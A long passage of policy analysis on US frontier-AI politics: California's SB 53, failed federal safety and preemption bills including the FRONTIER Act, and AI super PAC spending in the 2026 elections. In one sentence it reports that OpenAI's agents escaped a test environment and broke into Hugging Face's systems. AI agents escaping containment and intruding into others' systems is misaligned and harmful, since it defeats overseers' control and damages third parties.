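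These facts can't show whether companies chose other states for new offices or projects they would otherwise have put in California. SB 53 is also much weaker than SB 1047, so the warnings about the earlier bill could have been right even if the later law did no harm. A month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener himself said it was too soon to judge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

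Job losses would be hard to blame on SB 53 because the Bay Area's information industry was already losing jobs when California had no frontier safety law. CalMatters reported that the number of jobs in the industry fell by 1.3% between September 2024 and August 2025.

### Telling lobbying from economic fear

The best test would be a bill that threatened companies' profits but that nobody lobbied against. If officials still protected the companies, structural power would be the likely reason. The main frontier bills all attracted lobbying, so researchers have to look for less direct evidence.

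Hacker and Pierson's distinction between ruling out an option and shaping a law's details helps explain SB 53. Fear of lost investment could explain why the law created no liability for catastrophes, since liability might have affected developers' profits. It does not explain the narrower whistleblower protections well, because a developer would be unlikely to leave California over which workers could safely report dangers. The companies' pressure on Wiener's team explains that change better.

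The industry's preference for federal rules is harder to explain. If business has more structural power over states, AI companies should want states to regulate them, yet OpenAI called for Congress to do it. Perhaps the company expected Congress to pass something weaker, or nothing. The threat of Chinese competition may also give companies some of the power over Congress that the threat to move gives them over California's legislature. In its letter, OpenAI argued that federal rules would help the country keep its advantage over China.

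Lobbyists can also make officials more afraid of losing investment. OpenAI sent Newsom a copy of its letter about what California might lose. The letter made no difference if he had already reached the same conclusion. But if it persuaded him that the danger was greater than he had thought, the veto may have resulted from lobbying and structural power together, neither of which would have been enough alone. The most useful evidence would be an estimate by Newsom's staff, written before the companies contacted him, of the bill's effect on jobs or tax revenue.

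## Why Congress passed neither a safety law nor a ban on state laws

AI companies that fought state safety bills often said they wanted federal rules instead, but between 2023 and the start of December 2026 Congress passed neither a frontier AI safety statute nor a statute overriding state AI laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The lack of a safety law is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that voters decide these fights, and the lack of a preemption law is equally hard to reconcile with the view that money decides them.

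### Safety bills since 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI in the autumn of 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia came to the opening session, as did union and civil rights leaders. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap that asked for $32 billion a year for research and left safety rules to the committees. Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts soon after the forums ended, and the experts named agenda-setting more often than any other route of industry influence. The forums fit the description of agenda-setting, but they were also a sensible way for senators to learn about a subject few of them knew.

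Several proposals followed. In September 2023, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed licences for advanced models, though only in outline. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar wrote a bill requiring risk assessments for the most consequential AI systems, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved in July 2024 but the full Senate never voted on. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill on models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, two weeks before that Congress ended and its unfinished bills expired. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing, which has not become law either.

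None of the bills from 2023 and 2024 lost a floor vote. They ran out of time or never reached the floor, so there is no recorded decision that a researcher could trace to a lobbyist.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act within days, according to The Framework (2026). Hawley wrote to OpenAI about a Senate investigation, but the chance of a safety law before the November election might be remote, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed federal standards and independent audits before developers release the riskiest models. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework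 for Frontier AI* reported that senators had by then left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

### How the moratorium fell

The industry's best chance of preemption came in 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. In May the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its budget bill. The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, while most legislation needs 60 votes to end debate. A reconciliation bill may not include "extraneous matters", meaning provisions that have little to do with the budget. The House text broke that rule, according to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, got around the rule by tying the moratorium to federal broadband money.

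Cruz then needed nearly every Republican vote. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that the ban would let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and wanted Congress to pass laws on children's safety and privacy first. She and Cruz agreed on a softer version. According to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, Cantwell called it "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the ban.

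The 99–1 vote that followed makes the opposition look bigger than it probably was. The night before, at least four Republicans were on record against the moratorium: Blackburn, Susan Collins, Hawley and Rand Paul (Privacy Daily, *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*, 2025). Republicans held 53 seats, so those four left Cruz with at most 49 votes, and the true split might have been as close as 51–49. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, the remaining Republicans gained nothing by voting to keep it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina did, and Cruz himself voted to strike it. Eleven weeks later, Cruz called the idea "not at all dead" (Whitford, *State AI law moratorium proposal 'not at all dead'*, 2025).

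The moratorium's defeat still counts heavily against the idea that the industry can get what it wants from Congress by spending money. It failed because a few senators in the president's party objected, even though that party controlled both chambers and the 60-vote rule did not apply. But their objections were mostly about children, artists and consumers, so they are little guide to how the same senators would have voted on a narrower bill that overrode only frontier safety laws.

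### Other routes to preemption

In September 2025 Cruz published a framework for AI policy and introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. Technology trade groups backed the bill, but it had no co-sponsors, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. By November Republicans were "again shopping language" to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress nearly always passes it. Members of both parties objected, and Republican leaders left preemption out of the final text in December.

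President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. A photograph in Lau, Tolentino and colleagues' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) shows Cruz and David Sacks beside him. The order could direct lawsuits and withhold some federal money, but it could not repeal a state law. According to Broadband Breakfast, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules already override parts of laws like Colorado's. Butler's group disputed the commission's authority too.

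Lawsuits may have led Colorado to replace its AI act without an act of Congress. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law in court, and the state replaced it before any judge ruled. However, landlords and employers had their own complaints about the law, so the lawsuits may not have been the reason.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Blackburn had stopped the moratorium, but she did not oppose preemption in principle. Two days before the framework came out, she had released a draft bill and promised "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. But her draft also let people sue over deaths, injuries and financial losses caused by AI models, an idea that PYMNTS traced to the Democratic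 senator Dick Durbin. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* pointed out that the draft differed from the White House framework on liability and preemption.

### Federal duties in exchange for state powers

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried a compromise in which large developers would accept federal safety duties and states would give up some of their power to regulate them. The table lists their three versions alongside the earlier attempts.

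| Date | Proposal | New federal safety duties | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | None | No enforcement for ten years | Struck out by the Senate |
| November 2025 | Addition to the defence bill | None agreed | Enforcement blocked | Left out of the final text |
| March 2026 | White House framework | "Minimally burdensome" standard | Overridden by a national standard | No statute |
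| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Safety frameworks, audits, whistleblower protections | Three-year freeze on laws about developing models | Partly turned into the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | No new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, with no end date | Not passed |
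| November 2026 | Trahan's outline of a new version | More incident reporting, plus audits of AI systems that help build new models | Stricter state laws survive | Full text not yet published |

The June draft would have preempted state laws on developing AI models but let states regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new standard, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First and runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption a "generational mistake". ARI had begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state that week.

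Opposition then spread beyond the safety groups. On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the freeze, and a day later Massachusetts groups including Common Cause sent Trahan their own letter, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported. The legislators predicted that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

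The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, had a narrower preemption clause, and its duties were tougher than those in the state laws it would have displaced. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A breach lasting 30 days could therefore cost a developer $30 million, while the maximum for a violation under SB 53 is $1 million. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could also order suspensions of up to 90 days at a time for a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state frontier law gives officials.

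ARI acknowledged that the sponsors had dealt with some of its concerns but still objected to the preemption clause. It argued that the market for outside assessors would take years to develop while states would lose their powers immediately, and it noted that the clause no longer expired. The timing objection is a good one because there might have been less independent checking for a few years than under Illinois's law. The sponsors could have addressed it by delaying preemption until the assessors were in place.

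On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changed the clause to floor preemption, under which federal law overrides only weaker state rules. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Because states could still set stricter rules, the bill offers much less to Republicans who want a single national standard. The change met the safety groups' main objection, but the bill has probably lost its leading Republican's support as a result.

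### Obstacles that need no money

Most bills die in committee, regardless of who is spending. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as still pending. In the Senate, Cruz could decide when the Commerce Committee took up AI bills. He hoped to take them up on 29 July, but had scheduled nothing and probably needed the administration's approval first, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

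Outside reconciliation, a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. In the Congress of 2025 and 2026, a safety bill supported by every Democrat would have needed 13 Republicans, and a preemption bill supported by every Republican would have needed seven Democrats. The president can also veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), so sponsors of a safety bill had to expect opposition from Trump even if they found the votes. When Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, backed the FRONTIER Act, he justified compromise by saying Congress needed a bill that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law".

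Both parties were internally divided. Democrats disagreed over Trahan's compromise. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who accepts some preemption, said the difficulty was choosing the level, which was "not really all that agreed upon", as quoted in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

The administration could also act without Congress, which may have made a statute seem less urgent. In June 2026 Trump set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. That month his administration also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to an advanced model, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

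Congress has done little better on other technology laws. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024 but the House did not, and a year later the Senate Commerce Committee had not taken up the new version (Axios, 2025). House Republicans were still proposing a national privacy law in April 2026 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), which covers selected topics, lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act against sexual images published without consent. This record suggests that frontier safety bills would have struggled anyway, but it can't show that they would have struggled without industry money, because technology companies also lobbied on children's safety and privacy.

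Congress can pass a contested bill when enough members of both parties want something in it. In November 2026 the Senate voted 62–33 for an energy bill that speeds up approval of projects on federal land, including data centres and renewable power, and the House passed it 249–176 on 1 December, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). Environmental groups and several tribes fought the bill, but Trump had signalled that he would sign it. Faster construction benefits solar developers and oil producers as well as AI companies. A ban on state AI laws offered Democrats nothing comparable until Trahan and Obernolte added safety duties to it.

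### What lobbying could add

Federal lobbying reports don't show which side a company took, and public positions are only a little more informative. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) welcomed the White House framework. His group was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast, although the original bill came closer than any other in the House to the single standard he wanted. Perhaps CCIA's members thought the duties too burdensome. A photograph in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Cruz on 29 July, the day Cruz had wanted for his committee session, but nothing public shows what they discussed.

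The better argument for the influence of lobbying is that blocking a bill costs less than passing one. An invented example shows how much less. Suppose a safety bill has to clear six stages: a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, agreement between the chambers on one text, and the president's signature. Give it a 70% chance at each stage, and assume that the result at one stage does not affect the next. Its chance of becoming law is then:

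0.7⁶ ≈ 12%

| What changes | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% |
| Opponents halve its chance at one stage, to 35% | 6% |
| Supporters make one stage certain | 17% |
| Supporters raise every stage to 89% | 50% |

Opponents can halve the bill's chance of passing by concentrating on one committee chair. Supporters who completely win over the same chair raise that chance by only five percentage points, and they have to improve the bill's odds at every stage to bring it to 50 percent.

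In the same example, the bill fails 88 times in 100 if nobody lobbies against it and 94 times in 100 if opponents do. Lobbying therefore halves the bill's chance of passing, from 12% to 6%, but changes the outcome about six times in 100.

Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, which also helped the companies' opponents. ARI could concentrate on one congresswoman, while the industry needed both chambers and the president to get preemption. Lobbying faces fewer obstacles when a single official decides. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. That decision didn't need the votes of 60 senators, though its timing doesn't prove that Huang's lobbying caused it.

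### Whether both sides really lost

Companies that opposed frontier rules benefited from inaction in Congress only until Newsom signed SB 53. After that, they needed a federal ban on state AI laws. If lobbying controlled Congress, a ban should have passed at about that time. Republican leaders and the White House tried repeatedly to pass one in 2025 but failed.

Someone who thinks money decided the outcome can reply that the industry lost little. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure and modest fines, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have introduced daily penalties and let the federal government suspend models. A large developer could reasonably prefer a few mild state laws to that bill, even with preemption included. On this view, the industry didn't get its first choice but avoided the outcome it feared most. The argument is plausible, but it explains the lack of federal safety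 duties much better than the repeated failure of preemption bills that contained no such duties.

The lack of a federal safety law is only partly due to the industry, because some of the pressure on the main bipartisan bill came from people who wanted regulation. Safety groups could have accepted preemption in return for federal duties stronger than any state had enacted, but they preferred to keep the states free to go further. That choice made sense if they expected states to pass stricter laws, or doubted that the Trump administration would enforce a federal one.

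ARI's campaign only slightly supports Sacks's theory that donors drive the demand for regulation. Its advertisements came a year after the Senate had rejected the moratorium. Trahan adopted floor preemption in November 2026, after the advertisements, the protests in Massachusetts and the letter from the state legislators. By then her party had also won the House, so she no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill there. The election explains the timing at least as well as the advertising does. The state legislators had an obvious reason to defend their own powers, and nearly half of those who signed the letter were Republicans.

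### The next Congress

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. Democratic leaders can keep a Republican preemption bill off the floor, so another moratorium looks unlikely. A safety bill would need only four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and a few Republicans, including Hawley, have sponsored AI safety measures.

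The president will then be the harder obstacle. If Trump vetoed a safety bill, a united Democratic Party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Reconciliation would not avoid that problem, because he would have to sign the budget bill too. Rules for AI developers might also break the same restriction on extraneous matters that caused problems for Cruz in 2025.

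Committee rivalries have also continued since the election. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members of both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose safety bill the White House had opposed, said he was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, Keith reported. Butler did not expect one within a year either, and Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

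## What super PAC spending changed in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, weeks after the Senate struck out the moratorium on state AI laws, technology investors launched a super PAC network to influence the 2026 congressional elections. Supporters of regulation soon set up rival groups. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. They were among the largest single-issue groups of the election, but far from the largest spenders. NDTV Profit put spending by Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, at $166 million and Elon Musk's at more than $445 million.

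### Who paid for the networks

Leading the Future's lead committee passes money to two others, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. A third, Building the Future, began running ads for supporters of data centres in mid-October 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The four supplied about 93% of the $80.8 million listed in Tech Influence Watch's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker of federal election filings run by the writer Molly White. The network copied its structure from Fairshake and shares a strategist with it.

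Public First also has an arm for each party. Brad Carson leads the Democratic one, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values. Anthropic had given their parent nonprofit, Public First Action, $40 million by August 2026, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). Six people at Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $3.15 million directly to the super PACs, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Public First*.

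Anthropic gave to Public First on the condition that the money not pay for election work, which makes it harder to say who funded Public First's campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that Public First, a nonprofit, gave Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million in the second quarter of 2026. Public First's donors are not public, so outsiders can't trace that money to its source. Leading the Future has a similar nonprofit, Build American AI.

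Guardrails Alliance is much smaller. Two Democratic operatives founded it in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future, and its backers include union members, AI safety researchers, and current and former OpenAI employees.

Meta concentrated on state elections. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project, which fights state AI bills, and $65 million for two committees, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow. These sums may overlap, because Jenkins reports that Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million in total on state candidates. Both figures are budgets rather than actual spending. According to the Tech Oversight Project, a little over $20 million from AI companies, mostly Meta and Google, had reached state races by August. State legislators have written all the frontier safety laws so far, so this money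 may affect such bills more than the better-known spending on Congress.

### Why the totals differ

The two main networks' totals look very different in federal filings.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending reported for the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Federal independent expenditures in filings | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, by late October |
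| Share spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |
| Money the network said it had raised | $140 million | $80 million |
| Money its super PACs raised, according to the tracker | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |

The federal figures for independent expenditures leave out staff, consultants, most nonprofit activity, and races for governor. Leading the Future raised $80.8 million and had just over $20 million left, so it spent about $23 million on things other than federal independent expenditures, which is more than enough to explain the $54 million total.

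Public First's $63 million is harder to check because the figure comes from the group itself and more of its money went through a nonprofit. The October filings also predate some of its spending, including about $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado. Public First's super PACs appear to have spent more than they raised, but transfers from the nonprofit explain most of the difference.

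Leading the Future claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total included money raised by affiliated groups, and may also have included $25 million that the Brockmans had promised but never paid.

Filings are a safer basis than the two networks' overall totals for comparing 2026 with earlier elections. The filings show about $61 million in federal independent expenditures, roughly half of the $117 million that the overall totals suggest.

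### The Bores primary

New York's 12th congressional district, in the middle of Manhattan, reliably elects Democrats, so the winner of the Democratic primary usually wins the seat. Alex Bores entered the race in October 2025 after the incumbent, Jerry Nadler, decided to retire. A month later, Leading the Future promised to stop him because of his work on the RAISE Act.

One early advertisement against Bores said that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). AI groups' advertisements don't usually discuss AI so openly. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that they often told Democrats that a candidate would stand up to President Trump, and told Republicans that Trump had endorsed a candidate.

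Supporters of regulation spent far more on Bores than Leading the Future spent against him. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million, while the filings show $13.2 million. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, spent $3.3 million through his own super PAC, You Can Push Back, and Guardrails Alliance spent $285,000. Together, the groups spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores.

The race also involved issues other than AI and spending by people other than AI donors. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg provided $10 million in support for Micah Lasher, a state legislator who had once worked for him. Including Bloomberg's money, about $19 million was spent for Bores and about $18 million against him or for Lasher. The candidates also included Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family with a large social media following.

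Lasher won on 23 June 2026 with 39% of the vote. Bores came a close second and Schlossberg a distant third. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher had been the favourite. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Bores lost by only a few thousand votes, so Leading the Future's advertisements may have caused his defeat. But he might have done worse if the network had ignored him. In Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which supports AI regulation, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Much of the $19 million probably came in response to the attack, and the fight made him nationally known. But Calvin's comparison exaggerates the benefit to Bores, because little-known candidates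 in crowded primaries often start with low support and gain more without a famous opponent.

Bores's defeat did little to change the district's position on AI safety laws. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supports a moratorium on building data centres. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Still, Bores wrote the RAISE Act, and he would probably have put more work into a federal frontier safety law than Lasher will.

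### The backlash

Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised $20 million in ten days, and its organisers attributed this to anger at super PACs that attack supporters of regulation (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Carson called the primary "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed".

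The industry side lost one of its largest donors. The Brockmans were due to give Leading the Future a second $25 million in early 2026, but in June Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give more. He wrote in a message that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). OpenAI employees had criticised his first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance.

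NDTV Profit links the withdrawal to employees' anger after the Bores race, but the trouble started before the primary. The second donation was due in the first quarter and was already late when New Yorkers voted. OpenAI's statement that no outside political group spoke for it came ten days before Brockman's message, so by 20 June at the latest, three days before the primary. The campaign against Bores may well have caused the backlash, but his defeat cannot have caused all of it.

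Ron Conway, the only named Democratic funder of Leading the Future, distanced himself from the group in mid-October. He had given it $500,000 and said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Someone familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to repeat its campaign against Bores. The filings support this. Almost all of the network's $8.2 million in negative spending targeted Bores, and it spent almost nothing attacking anyone else before November. It still had over $20 million at the end, so a lack of money does not explain the change.

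### The general election

Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote. Reports of the network's spending on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million, and later filings show $5.2 million, including money from her primary campaign.

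American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republican House candidates who lost, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The group also campaigned against Flint and against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles who lost to a challenger it supported, Angela Gonzalez-Torres.

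Public First helped two politicians well known for writing state AI laws reach Congress. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Wiener won his House race in San Francisco. In Colorado, Larsen's super PAC spent $977,000 on Manny Rutinel in the primary, and Public First spent about $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Rutinel defeated Evans.

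Public First did worse with Republican candidates. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a primary in Alabama and $857,000 on Scott Singer in Florida, and both lost in November. Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported with more than $300,000 in his primary.

### Why success rates do not measure influence

NDTV Profit reported that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won (85%), compared with ten of Public First's 17 (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time, so its final rate could be as high as 90%. Neither rate shows whether the money changed a result, because the networks chose different kinds of races.

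An invented example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose candidates in safe seats have a 95% chance of winning without any outside help, and those in competitive seats have a 40% chance. The expected number of winners is then:

expected wins = safe candidates × 0.95 + competitive candidates × 0.40

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in safe seats | 40 | 6 |
| Candidates in competitive seats | 8 | 11 |
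| Expected wins with no effect from money | 41.2 of 48 | 10.1 of 17 |

These totals are almost the same as the real ones, even though neither network's spending affects the results in the example. If Network A's advertising instead raised each competitive candidate's chance of winning from 40% to 45%, its expected number of wins would rise by 0.4, which is too small a change to detect in a count of winners.

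Success rates also depend on whether one counts seats or dollars. White's *Election results* examines primary spending by crypto and AI groups in 88 of the seats on the November ballot. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of those seats, or 91%, but 28% of their money had gone to the losing side.

The Democratic wave makes November's results even harder to interpret. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, reported that the country voted a little over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. In a race that shifted by four points, a Republican who had led by three would lose by one, even if advertising had worked as intended and gained her half a point. A Democrat who had trailed by three would win without any help from advertising.

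Donors also respond when a candidate is in trouble. Building the Future joined the South Carolina race in its final weeks because Graham's seat looked less and less secure. Carson told Miller and colleagues that Graham's defeat shows "being pro-data center can't help you". Her support for data centres may have contributed to her loss, but it is only one possible reason, as Democrats were winning across the country that night.

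In White's tally of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, the side that crypto and AI groups supported lost nine, and $74.7 million went to losing campaigns. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, so the total is weak evidence about AI super PACs.

A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with a forecast made before the money arrived, and with the results of similar candidates who received none. Even that test might show little effect, because most of Leading the Future's candidates were already likely to win, and spending can hardly raise a 95% chance of winning.

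### Whether the threat worked

Super PACs can influence legislation without winning many elections if legislators change their behaviour to avoid an attack. White told WYSU that one new member of Congress would not have had much effect on AI regulation, and that whichever side won the Bores race would use the victory "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". Kovacevich made a similar point to Rogelberg, saying that Leading the Future wanted politicians to know it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted to promise them support.

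The crypto industry's experience shows that such a threat can spread and still fail. Fairshake spent heavily against Brown in 2024, when he lost his Senate seat, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that opposing crypto was "a good way to end your career". Brown won a Senate seat two years later despite even more crypto spending against him.

Legislators would take Leading the Future's threat most seriously if an attack seemed both likely and damaging. The network had promised to oppose candidates across the country, but it attacked almost nobody except Bores. It spent little or nothing against Wiener and Rutinel, even though both had written important state AI laws and Carson had said he would welcome another expensive fight in Colorado.

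It also left Lasher alone, although he had co-sponsored the bill that made Bores a target. Politicians might reasonably conclude that they can vote for a safety bill but should not write one. That would still help the industry, since someone has to draft and defend a bill.

The clearest evidence of deterrence would be a sponsor saying she dropped a bill because of a super PAC. Few legislators would want to admit that, so a lack of such statements would not prove much. Axios reported that the White House pressured Doug Fiefia to drop his AI transparency bill in Utah, but that is not evidence about super PACs. He then criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, won, and said he would keep working on the issue. Governor Hochul's staff had probably begun rewriting the RAISE Act before the first advertisement against Bores appeared, so the rewrite is not a clear case of deterrence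 either.

Illinois is better evidence that the threat had limits. The state House passed SB 315 with no votes against it, and Governor Pritzker signed it 13 days after Bores lost. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so its sponsors had less reason to expect an attack. The case cannot show how legislators would treat a bill that the whole industry opposed.

Supporting a candidate does not guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, but he backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Public First had also run ads for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption. With money from both sides, he had less to lose by disappointing one. He also led the Republican field from the start, so he may not have needed either group's help.

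Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million from Leading the Future, is a weaker counter-example. He called for "federal guardrails" after winning, but the network says it wants a federal framework too. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000, stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is close to the network's position. Leading the Future may have chosen him because he already held that view.

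Calvin told Politico that Leading the Future was "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the Bores race, but that politicians no longer seemed to fear it by the end. He has an interest in politicians believing this, but the network's retreat from negative advertising supports his claim. The threat may be more serious in state legislatures, where a few hundred thousand dollars goes further because campaigns cost less. Leading the Future endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures, and Meta's committees concentrate on state races.

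The state sessions that begin in January 2027 will better test whether super PACs frighten legislators. If they do, legislators who face another primary should introduce fewer safety bills than before, while those who are retiring or term-limited should change less. If both groups introduce fewer, that would suggest another cause, such as legislators waiting for Congress to act.

### Before the new Congress votes

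The new members elected in November have not yet voted on AI. Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed had little record on the subject, so it will be hard to tell whether the money changed their positions. For incumbents with a record, researchers could compare their votes before and after the spending, and with the votes of similar members who received no support.

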